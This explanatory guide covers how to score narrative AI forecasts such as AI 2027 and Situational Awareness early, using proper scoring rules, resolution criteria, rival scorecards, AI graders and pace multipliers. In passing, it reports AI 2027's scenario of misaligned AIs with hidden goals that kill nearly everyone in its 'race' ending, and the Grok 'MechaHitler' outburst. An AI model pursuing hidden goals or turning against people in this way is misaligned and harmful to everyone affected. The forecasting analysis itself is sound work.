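# How to score narrative AI forecasts before their deadlines pass

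## What a narrative forecast claims and what it means to score one

A narrative AI forecast is a story with dated events about how artificial intelligence will develop, offered by its writer as a guess at what will happen. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) and *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) are two well-known examples. The date on a forecast's main claim is its headline deadline, which is 2027 for both. People who have to make decisions before then want to know how far to trust the story, so they give it an early score, which is a grade made before the headline deadline passes.

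Narrative forecasts resemble the planning scenarios that armed forces and companies write to rehearse a crisis. Planners make no claim about how probable the crisis is. Their exercise succeeds if it exposes a weak point in the plans, whether or not the crisis comes, so it shouldn't be graded on accuracy. The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues shares some features with these exercises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played rehearsals) and compare their work to the US military's gaming of a conflict over Taiwan. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that they also wanted to give other people something concrete to dispute. But their foreword calls the scenario their "best guess" and gives "predictive accuracy" as the goal, so readers can fairly judge it on accuracy.

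A single forecasting question is much narrower than a narrative. It concerns one observable event or number, and it comes with resolution criteria, a written rule for which observations will make the claim count as true or false. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey built from such questions, including some about scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. Separate questions leave out the connections between events. Epoch AI points out that people can expect human-level AI to be far off without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI. Its example is the difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that such AI is decades away. The writer of a narrative also commits to the connections, such as a particular test score leading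 to a certain amount of automation, which then leads a government to react in a certain way.

### Two examples

*AI 2027* appeared on April 3, 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, the group that produced it. Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean came from AI policy work, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI in March 2027 that can do all its coding. That AI speeds up the company's research, which leads within about a year to superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030, and a "slowdown" ending, in which the company switches to a safer design in time.

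The claims in *AI 2027* vary widely in how easily they can be checked. In footnotes, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. Anyone can look up those scores, as well as the forecast 30% rise in the stock market during 2026 and the 10,000-person protest in Washington. Other events would happen out of public view, such as OpenBrain's algorithms improving 50% faster in early 2026 than they would without AI help, and Chinese spies stealing its best model in February 2027. The hidden goals of the later AIs are even harder to check, because no existing instrument can measure them. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the forecast up to the end of 2026 largely on extending trends. They were less certain about 2027, when AI goes from mostly being able to do a research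 engineer's job to beating humans at everything, and thought the true speed could be up to about five times slower or faster.

*Situational Awareness* is closer to an extended argument than to a story. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, released it on June 4, 2024, and Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) was disputing its assumptions by August. It has 165 pages and five chapters, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Aschenbrenner's main claim is that it is "strikingly plausible" that AI models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He also claims that AI will outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, that the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human experts across the board) by 2027 or 2028,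 and that superintelligence will arrive by the end of the decade.

The chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* gives the reasoning behind the 2027 date. Aschenbrenner observes that the computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year (roughly threefold), and that better algorithms had added about as much again. He extends both trends for four years past GPT-4 and adds what he calls "unhobbling", changes such as giving a chatbot tools so that it can act as an agent. A grader has to choose which figure to score, because the two trends compound to a 10,000-fold increase over four years, but Aschenbrenner's summary figure is about 100,000-fold, which requires at least one of them to grow faster than its past trend. He also gives no probability for the forecast, only the phrase "strikingly plausible". One reader might take that to mean 20% and another 60%,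 and if 2027 ends without such models they will disagree about how wrong he was.

### How ordinary scoring works

Forecasters normally avoid that disagreement by stating a number. Suppose someone gives a 40% probability to the claim that an AI company will have automated all its coding by the end of 2027. Write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is

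B = (p − o)²

and lower is better. If the event happens, this forecaster gets (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever in fact occurred:

L = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

Higher logarithmic scores are better, and zero is the best possible. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 40% gets ln(0.4) = −0.92. The two formulas differ most in how they treat misplaced certainty. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

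Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is q but announces p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q, so the expected penalty is smallest when the forecaster announces q. Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If a grader used the absolute difference between p and o, a forecaster who believed 40% would expect a penalty of 0.4 + 0.2p, and would do best by announcing 0%.

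Neither formula works without o. Before the outcome is known, we can calculate only an expected score, which requires a probability for the event itself. Using the forecaster's own 40%, the expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. But everyone who says 40% gets 0.24, whether they studied the question for a year or picked the number at random. Using someone else's probability, the result mostly reflects how far the two people disagree. If the event happens early, the forecast can be scored at once, but if it doesn't happen, the forecast can't be scored until the last day of 2027.

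### The most likely year, the median year and the whole story

A forecast of a date spreads probability over many years, and forecasters can summarize it as a single year in more than one way. The modal year is the most likely one. The median year is the one by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. For AI milestones (defined levels of capability whose arrival people try to forecast), the two often differ because the spread has a long tail. A milestone can arrive decades after the most likely year but only a few years before it.

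Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the other 48% spread thinly over later years and "never". The modal year is 2027, but the median year is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is 25%. If 2027 ends without AGI, the forecaster's Brier score for that deadline is 0.25², or about 0.06, which is fairly good. A critic who read the same forecast as a flat prediction of AGI by the end of 2027 would treat the probability as 100% and calculate a score of 1.

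*AI 2027* invites exactly this mistake, starting with its title. On November 22, 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". It reads in part: "2027 was our modal (most likely) year at the time of publication". The note adds that "our medians were somewhat longer". According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. (Several newspapers later compared the old modal year with newer medians, which made the authors' change of mind look bigger than it was.)

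*AI 2027* is set in 2027 partly because that was Kokotajlo's median when the project began. By publication his median had moved to 2028. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning there was only about a one-in-five chance of anything faster. The scenario's date was therefore not its authors' median at publication. They disclosed this at launch, but later admitted that they hadn't done so very prominently.

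The probability of the whole story is close to zero, because each added detail can only lower the chance that everything in it happens. Lifland readily concedes this. For instance, he recalls the team giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the scenario's specific guess about the AIs' goals. Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have fixed the problem, because the story would then be too calm. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. In any given month, most likely nothing very strange happens, but over two years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. He thinks that *AI 2027* probably still has too few wild events.

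That is a reasonable defense of a detailed story, but an author could use it to dismiss any miss as mere detail. Knowing which parts the authors meant seriously limits that excuse. Lifland says they tried to write what they thought most likely on some questions, including the timeline, whether the AIs turn out misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and government involvement. The rest was there to fill out the story. A grader who counts every sentence equally will penalize the authors unfairly for misses in those added details and may be too lenient about the timeline.

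### Three reasons to score early

People who grade these forecasts early are often trying to do different things, and a good deal of argument comes from not saying which.

Some people want to grade the text by counting how many of its predictions are coming true. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, a forum post from mid-2026, marked three of Aschenbrenner's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to judge. This kind of tally doesn't require probabilities or depend on who wrote the forecast.

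Grading the forecaster is harder because it requires knowing what the person believed, with probabilities if possible, across more than one prediction. *AI 2027* can receive only one grade as a text, but Kokotajlo and Lifland, who both put their names to it, had medians three years apart. If AGI arrives in 2031, the text will have been four years early and Lifland's median exactly right. Kokotajlo's record also includes a scenario from August 2021, which Alexander considers remarkably accurate despite some misses, such as predicting US restrictions on chip exports to China for mid-2024 when they came in late 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared whole groups of forecasters by checking their predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated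 AI the most, along with the general public, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

The remaining aim is to update one's own view of what comes next, and a forecast with a bad grade can still help with that. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. Progress on the measurable items was running at about 65% of the predicted speed, a pace multiplier of 0.65. That is a poor grade, since progress had fallen more than a third short of the predicted pace within nine months. But the figure let them recalculate the scenario's later dates. If progress continued at that pace, the run from full coding automation to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the scenario, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research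 staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* of August 2026, Kokotajlo describes the method as writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are roughly following it and how fast, and then shifting the rest of the forecast to match. Whether events are "roughly" following the trajectory is a matter of judgment, and if they have gone in another direction, a speed ratio means nothing.

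A correct prediction can also be uninformative. The late 2025 section of *AI 2027* describes how companies train a model to follow a written specification of its behavior. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked this as true, but noted that it was already true when they published. Someone expecting AGI in 2027 and someone expecting it in 2060 would both have predicted it, so it gives neither a reason to change their timeline.

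A reader who took February's later dates as settled would have had to move them earlier again within nine months. A note added in July 2026 raised the 65% to about 75%, and in August the same authors put the figure at roughly 70% to 90%. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used a different measure, how much AI was speeding up AI research itself, and found it five months ahead of the scenario. Its authors now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Each time, the scenario gave them a schedule to measure against.

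## Turning a story into claims that can be checked

Someone has to turn a story's sentences into claims with resolution criteria before anyone can compare the story with events. Some forecasters do this themselves. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline. Narrative writers usually leave this work to the grader, whose choices can decide the verdict before any evidence comes in.

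### From a paragraph to a list of claims

The late 2026 part of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a paragraph on jobs and the economy. Its five sentences contain about ten claims. In the scenario, AI has taken some jobs and created others. The stock market has risen 30% in 2026, led by OpenBrain, Nvidia and the companies that have made the best use of AI. The job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil" because AIs can do everything a computer science degree teaches, while people who can manage teams of AIs are earning a fortune. Business gurus give career advice, people generally fear the next wave of AIs, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

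The grader has to separate these and write a rule for each, since the market could rise 30% while Nvidia lags behind it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) give good instructions for writing such rules, originally meant for an AI system. Every important term needs a definition. The period needs a start date, an end date and a time zone. The rule should rely on a source that is certain to exist when the period ends, such as a monthly statistic, rather than a report that a consultancy may never publish. A person should be able to find the answer in about ten minutes. If a term is hard to define, they suggest asking about something narrower that would go with it. For instance, a question about war between China and Taiwan could instead ask whether either side fires more than ten missiles at the other within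 24 hours.

Applied to the paragraph from *AI 2027*, the recipe gives something like this:

| Assertion | Possible resolution criteria | What the grader had to add |
|---|---|---|
| The stock market rises 30% in 2026 | The S&P 500 closes 2026 at least 30% above its close for 2025 | The index, and "at least" |
| Nvidia helps lead the rise | Nvidia's shares gain a larger percentage than the S&P 500 over the same period | The meaning of "led" |
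| The junior software job market is in turmoil | A job site's monthly index of US postings for entry-level developers is at least 20% lower in December 2026 than in December 2025 | Almost everything, including the 20% |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Between October 1 and December 31, 2026 (Eastern time), AP or Reuters reports a crowd of at least 10,000 at one protest there whose main demand concerns AI | The start date and the source of the count |
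| AI takes some jobs and creates others | None; leave it out and record the omission | |

Kokotajlo and colleagues never mention a 20% fall in job postings, so another grader could reasonably use unemployment among recent graduates instead and reach the opposite verdict. Even the stock market claim requires a decision, because under "at least 30%" a rise of 60% counts as a success, although it is further from the forecast than a rise of 10%. It helps to write the rules before looking up the results, because a grader who already knows that postings fell by 15% may decide that 15% counts as turmoil.

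One instruction in the recipe doesn't suit grading an existing forecast. Bosse and colleagues tell their system to move numerical thresholds to where the outcome is most uncertain, because they want questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones. Someone grading *AI 2027* has to keep the 30% threshold, however unlikely it looks, because moving it would change the forecast being graded.

### Four kinds of vagueness

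Rules like these are hard to write because the original wording can be vague about what has to happen (the predicate), who or what it has to happen to (the scope), when it has to happen, and how sure the author is.

*Situational Awareness* uses the term "AGI" vaguely. Within one chapter, Aschenbrenner applies it to models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, models as smart as experts that can work beside us, and systems that can automate basically every job that people could do remotely. A company might automate its own research while accountants carry on much as before. Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers would quickly remove the remaining obstacles. He may be right, but that is a further prediction, and a grader who treats "AGI by 2027" as one claim merges it with the prediction that AI research will be automated.

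Graders can add vagueness of their own. In the introduction, Aschenbrenner writes that machines will "outpace college graduates" by 2025/26. In the two-year scorecard of June 2026, a writer who posts as Edison adds the words "across knowledge work" and marks the claim as on track, partly because a leading model scored about 83% on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. A model could easily score that high and still fail Edison's other test. Edison would change the verdict to wrong if, by the end of 2026, models still couldn't complete most entry-level tasks without a human cleaning up afterwards.

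The scope of claims about OpenBrain is unclear because it could stand for several real companies. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented it to avoid singling out a real company, and they give it revenue of $35 billion in 2026. A grader could compare that figure with the revenue of OpenAI, of the company that earns most from AI, or of the company with the best model, and these may be different companies. Footnotes can also narrow a claim's scope. In the scenario, there are no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as the chatbot outbursts of 2023 and 2024, but a footnote excludes incidents that users provoke. When xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, partly because users prompted it and partly on its own, Lifland and Kokotajlo couldn't say how much the incident should count.

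Dates are vague when they have no clear last day. "By 2025/26" could mean the end of either year, and a year is a long time in AI. Aschenbrenner gives "27/28" for some form of government AGI project, but he also writes that it will be under way "before long", and a claim with that deadline can never be marked wrong. The headings in *AI 2027*, such as "Late 2025", are better, though a grader still has to decide when "late" begins.

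Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" is the clearest example of vague confidence. Later in the same chapter he writes, "We are on course for AGI by 2027," then warns that "the error bars are large". Elsewhere he allows a "very real chance" that progress stalls. Axios kept the words "strikingly plausible" when it summarized the claim in June 2024, but two years later Edison summarized the essay only as having "predicted AGI by 2027". A grader who can't ask the author for a probability should report the score for a range of them. If 2027 ends without AGI, the Brier score would be 0.09 for a forecaster who meant 30% and 0.49 for one who meant 70%.

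### Which reading to grade

When the wording allows several claims, a grader needs a rule for choosing among them. Taking the words literally is the easiest rule to apply consistently, but a technicality can then decide the verdict. A grader can instead ask what a careful reader would have understood at the time. This keeps later events from influencing the interpretation, but it requires evidence of how people read the text then, such as early reviews. A third option is to go by the spirit of the claim, meaning the author's main point. Some people, usually those sympathetic to the forecaster, choose whichever reading is easiest to defend in hindsight. Nearly every vague forecast passes under this last rule, so a pass is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

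In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra reviews ten forecasts she made that January and judges one by its spirit, to her own disadvantage. She had given only a 20% chance that by the end of the year AI could write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Several people told her that the agents still couldn't explain the results well enough to write the papers. Cotra accepted that this made the outcome ambiguous, but she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she considered the forecast "beaten in spirit". Nobody else could have known that she meant this, but we can trust such a reading more when it makes the forecaster look too cautious, as here,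 than when it excuses a miss.

All four rules apply to the claim that Edison labels "Open source fades", the only one of eight marked wrong. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner wrote that "open source will have a much harder time competing". He was discussing the shortage of training data. AI companies used to publish their methods, which let outsiders copy them, but they had begun to keep their best ideas secret. He expected some companies to pull ahead as a result.

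Taken literally, this claim is a comparison with the past and has no deadline. Edison's evidence is that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about three to six months behind the best closed ones in June 2026. To test the literal claim, we would also need to know how far behind they were in June 2024. Edison doesn't give that figure, so the claim is unresolved under this rule.

A careful reader in 2024 would probably have expected open models to fall well behind, so a gap of a few months counts against Aschenbrenner. This is the rule Edison claims to follow. But Edison mainly defends the verdict by appealing to the spirit of the claim, arguing that Aschenbrenner's policies, such as guarding model weights like state secrets, depend on secrecy giving the US a lasting lead. This is quite a good argument, because if a rival can download a nearly equal model a few months later,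 locking down the labs only delays the rival. A commenter, NickLaing, replied that open models are still far behind the frontier and not close enough to make an arms race less urgent, which would mean that the claim holds even in spirit.

The hindsight rule gives Aschenbrenner a clear success, since the very best models are still closed. Edison acknowledges this reading and rejects it.

In the exchange with NickLaing, Edison conceded that "fade" and "no durable moat" are different claims, then defended only the verdict of "clear miss" on the narrow wording. But "fade" is a paraphrase, and it is a stronger claim than "a much harder time competing". On this evidence, a careful reader would call the forecast a probable miss, which is a weaker verdict than "clearly wrong".

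### Rival gradings of *Situational Awareness*

Nathan Delisle graded Aschenbrenner's essay before Edison did, in a June 2025 audit that Edison relies on for the verdict on computing power. The audit covered only quantities. Delisle worked out where three drivers of progress (training compute, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling) and five indicators, such as AI investment and revenue, should have been by mid-2025, then compared those values with public data. Some of the values were Delisle's own estimates. For example, Aschenbrenner expected the largest training clusters to have about 100,000 top-end chips in 2024 and a million in 2026, so Delisle interpolated roughly 300,000 for 2025. The largest confirmed clusters were two to three times smaller.

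Overall, Delisle found the predicted pace "roughly supported". That finding means little for unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner had called hard to put on the same scale as computing power. Delisle tested a rate of half an order of magnitude a year and concluded that the true figure was between 0.2 and 0.9, a range that many rival forecasts would also have fitted.

*How did Leopold do?* (Harris, March 2026) covered the whole essay. Harris had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, check the essay's key claims against evidence from the web. Google's Gemini then criticized the results in two rounds. Harris wrote the prompts and worked on the framing and presentation. The summary first called revenue the clearest miss, because the best figure was $60 billion a year against a predicted $100 billion by mid-2026. Harris softened the wording after a commenter pointed out that being off by less than a factor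 of two wasn't so bad, especially in March, before the deadline. Another commenter, huw, considered a US–China arms race the crux of the essay and saw no evidence of one. Harris agreed that the evaluation had underemphasized the subject and added a section on it.

Edison's scorecard reduced the essay to eight broad claims, gave each one a label, and stated in advance what evidence would change several of the verdicts. Here is how the three compare:

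| Claim | Delisle, June 2025 | Harris, March 2026 | Edison, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute and algorithms | Roughly on trend | Algorithms ahead | On track |
| AI investment | On trend | Ahead | On track, exceeded |
| AI revenue | Several months behind | Behind | Behind, but not among the eight |
| Open models struggle | Not graded | Missed | Wrong |
| US government AGI project | Not graded | Response behind, deadline still ahead | Open |
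| AGI by 2027 | Plausible under conditions | Unresolved, more credible than six months earlier | Open |

The agreement among the three checks is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. Edison took the verdict on compute from Delisle and one of the revenue figures from Harris, and both Edison and Harris used Claude for much of their research.

Edison's verdict on revenue was quickly out of date. Edison thought revenue was behind the forecast however it was counted, with OpenAI at about $25 billion a year and Anthropic at nearly $20 billion in the spring. By Todd's count, the two together had reached $100 billion by July. The forecast therefore came true about on time if it meant their combined revenue, but not if it meant a single company's, because neither had reached that figure alone.

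Harris and Edison disagree about the government project mainly because they grade different things. Harris compared the government's response so far with the pace Aschenbrenner described and found it slow. Edison is leaving the prediction open until its deadline. Both approaches are defensible, as long as readers don't take "open" to mean "on schedule".

Edison's rule for grading Aschenbrenner's claim of AGI by 2027 is more lenient than the claim itself. Edison will mark the claim wrong if no system has automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by January 1, 2028, and has asked readers to help define "meaningful" before then. Aschenbrenner wrote of systems that could *fully* do the work. If an AI did a third of it, Edison might not mark the claim wrong, even though that AI would fall well short of what Aschenbrenner described.

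In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) chose different claims and got more mixed results. By May 21, 2026, most of the technical and infrastructure forecasts that Dubach examined had come true or had evidence behind them, including the shift toward models that spend longer thinking before they answer. Most of the political forecasts had not, and US export controls had loosened where Aschenbrenner expected them to tighten. However, Dubach describes the government takeover of AI labs as a proposal in some places and as a prediction in others. If it was a proposal, the government's failure to act on it doesn't make it a false forecast. Dubach is also too generous about AMD's forecast, which Aschenbrenner cited, of a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027. AMD later reaffirmed the forecast, but that doesn't show whether it came true.

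### How the choice of claims shapes the grade

Most of the checkable claims in *Situational Awareness* are about spending, chips and test scores. Its claims about strategy and government matter at least as much to anyone setting policy, but they take longer to resolve and leave more room for argument. Edison admits that this biases any scorecard toward numbers. A grader can at least reveal the bias by publishing the full list of assertions, including those left out. In the paragraph from *AI 2027*, only four of about ten assertions are in the table with a usable rule, and one of those depends on an invented threshold.

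The bias can run in either direction. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, favors specific, near-term predictions because they can be evaluated sooner, and it found that most of those about 2025 had overestimated AI. It notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect a lot from AI. Cotra's bias probably ran the other way. She chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI, so her finding that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she expected may exaggerate progress in general.

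Related claims cause a different error. When companies spend more on AI, they buy more chips, build larger clusters and use more electricity, so one investment boom can make four forecasts come true. If n claims all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent claims. Five claims with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2. The correlation is usually a guess, but the formula shows how little a long list may add. A simple remedy is to put claims with a common cause into one group and give each group equal weight. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this for *AI 2027*, where seven of their fifteen measured predictions were about computing power.

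Claims that were already true at publication, like the passage on model specifications in *AI 2027*, should get no credit. Predictions that a trend will continue are harder to judge. Training compute had already been growing for more than a decade when Aschenbrenner predicted that the trend would continue, so he deserves some credit, but less than if he had predicted a change. Dubach similarly argues that a diligent reader of industry analysis could have put together most of the technical forecasts in 2024, and that the new part was committing to a dated story in which they all compound.

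### AI systems as question writers and graders

Checking claims by hand is slow, so several groups of graders have handed the work to AI. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, resolving a question carefully by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with AI help.

Bosse and colleagues tested how well this works on ordinary forecasting questions. They gave AI agents 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, from which the agents drafted 14,073 questions. The agents searched the web to refine the questions, then rated them for quality, ambiguity and how easily another agent could resolve them. Keeping only those with top marks on all three and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, all due to resolve between October and December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, which then went to a fourth agent running Claude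 Opus 4.5.

A human expert checked a random 100 of the answers and found four errors. In two, the system had answered yes instead of no, or the reverse. In the other two, it had answered a question that it should have thrown out because the necessary data didn't exist. Starting from a uniform prior, four errors in 100 gives an estimated error rate of (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%, hence the headline accuracy of about 95%. The expert threw out three of the 100 questions, and the same calculation gives 3.9%, so about 96% of the questions were sound. On Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions, roughly 92% are sound. Outside forecasters judged 8% of a separate sample to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

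These results are good, but they don't carry over to narrative forecasts. The system discarded about nine in ten of its drafts, whereas a grader of *AI 2027* can't drop a central claim because it is awkward to check. The agents also did worst when they had to search a database through a form, or confirm that something hadn't happened when nobody would have reported it if it had. The second problem is common in *AI 2027*, where the Defense Department "quietly" expands its contracts with OpenBrain and China steals secrets from the company. Newer models may search better, but they still can't find records that were never made public.

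AI graders also give different scores to the vague claims that people disagree about. For *AI predictions 2025 report card*, Dan Taylor-Watt had several models mark his predictions out of ten. Gemini gave 9 to his prediction that Meta would bring AI image and video tools to the masses. Claude gave it 7, marking it down because an Instagram feature was missing and rivals had done more. Claude and ChatGPT both gave zero to a more specific prediction, that OpenAI would rename ChatGPT "Chat".

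Cotra had a similar experience with two models, Fable and Sol. Fable's verdict was that an AI had probably organized a child's birthday party by August 2026 without anyone documenting it, while Sol rated the forecast as still unmet. Fable's first verdict on another forecast was that AI could already make a coherent four-minute film from a short prompt. When Cotra asked the models for the best examples, they could find only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming, and she kept the forecast marked as unmet. Asking for a specific example takes little effort and would catch many verdicts that rest on a company's advertising.

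Paraphrases also need to be checked against the original forecast. In March 2026, Harris posted a reply in which Claude said Aschenbrenner had predicted that open source would "fade" and that proprietary algorithms would create a durable American moat. In June, Edison, who credits Harris's post as an inspiration and also worked with Claude, used almost the same wording for the claim to be graded. If either had quoted Aschenbrenner's sentence next to the verdict, readers could have seen how much stronger the paraphrase was.

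## Intermediate checkpoints and the pace of progress

A checkpoint is a claim in the story that comes due before the story's main claim. The predictions in *AI 2027* for 2025 and 2026 are checkpoints for its account of 2027. A grader can check whether each one came true and can also use its date to estimate how fast events are moving compared with the story, for example when a test score predicted for August is reached in November.

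Some forecasters publish a date without any checkpoints, as Anthropic did when it predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but says intermediate predictions would have been welcome. It then works out what progress through 2027 would have to look like for the prediction to be likely. Anyone can build checkpoints for a date this way, but they are weaker evidence than the forecaster's own because the forecaster may have expected a different route to that date.

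### From a missed checkpoint to a speed

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared nine months of events with the trajectory in *AI 2027* so that they could adjust its remaining dates. That adjustment depends on the pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the story predicted. A grader can get a number for it from a single checkpoint in two ways:

share of gain = (actual level − starting level) / (predicted level − starting level)

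share of time = (months the story takes to reach the actual level) / (months that really passed)

On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, the starting score was 72%, the prediction for mid-2025 was 85%, and the best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The share of gain is 2.5/13, or 0.19. To calculate the share of time, the grader has to assume a path between the starting score and the prediction. On a straight line from the start of April to the end of August, the predicted score rises by 2.6 points a month and reaches 74.5% after about one month. Five months had actually passed, so the share of time is also 0.19.

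The two results agree because the line is straight. Many AI trends are closer to exponential, and then the results differ. Suppose a story predicts that a quantity will double every four months, or grow eightfold in a year, but it actually grows fourfold. It has made 3/7 of the predicted gain, or 43%. In the story, the quantity grows fourfold in eight months, so the share of time is 8/12, or 67%. A grader who wants to recalculate dates needs the share of time, because only that share measures how fast progress is moving relative to the story.

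OpenAI's valuation is an easier case because it did reach the predicted level, but late. The company was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI's reached that level in October. Growth that took two or three months in the scenario therefore took about six, which gives a multiplier between a third and a half. Lifland later estimated the multiplier at 44%.

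### The 65% figure and its revisions

Lifland and Kokotajlo combined 15 measurable predictions. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method, a range they summarized as roughly 65%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

The direct average is higher largely because seven of the predictions are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight would have to average only 0.53 for the overall mean to be 0.75. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category average because most of their uncertainty is about how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce, and they can track capability directly. Their choice is sensible, and they also published the direct average for readers who prefer it.

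The July 2026 revision to about 75% is easy to confuse with the 75% from February, which came only from averaging the 2025 results in a different way.

The AI Futures Project's August range of 70% to 90% reflects different choices of items and averaging methods, but the overall list had also changed. The graders dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench, one of the worst misses. They also left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. Retiring old checkpoints can be reasonable, since a test score from mid-2025 is weak evidence about progress in 2026. But removing a low-scoring item can raise the average even if progress hasn't sped up, so a grader who changes the list should also report the new result on the old list.

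Even with a fixed list, the multiplier is an average over the whole period since publication, so it responds slowly to recent changes. Suppose it was 0.65 after nine months and 0.75 after sixteen. Progress would have covered 5.85 months of the story by the first date and 12 months by the second. Over the seven months in between, it would have averaged 6.15/7, or about 0.88 of the predicted speed. Someone projecting forward would want both this recent rate and the overall average.

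### Projecting the rest of the story

In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence spans 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. To get new dates, a grader divides both numbers by the multiplier and counts forward from that month.

| Pace multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the story's own dates) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
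| 0.58 (lowest category average, February) | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 (headline figure, February) | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 (July revision) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 (median of single predictions, February) | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The row for 0.65 matches Lifland and Kokotajlo's range of late 2027 to mid-2029. Three of the rows use the same 2025 data, but their dates for the start of the takeoff range from May 2027 to April 2028. The dates also depend on which event is treated as the start. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) gives the scenario's date for superhuman coders as March 2027, 23 months after the scenario was published. These are AIs that can do any coding task the best company engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. At 0.65, their arrival moves to March 2028, three months later than the start of the takeoff in the table.

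The authors got their adjusted range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 from the AI Futures Model, their simulation of AI progress. They first chose settings that put the takeoff on the 65% dates with no slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, then added the slowdown to get the new dates. This is reasonable, but the result depends on the simulation as well as on the checkpoints.

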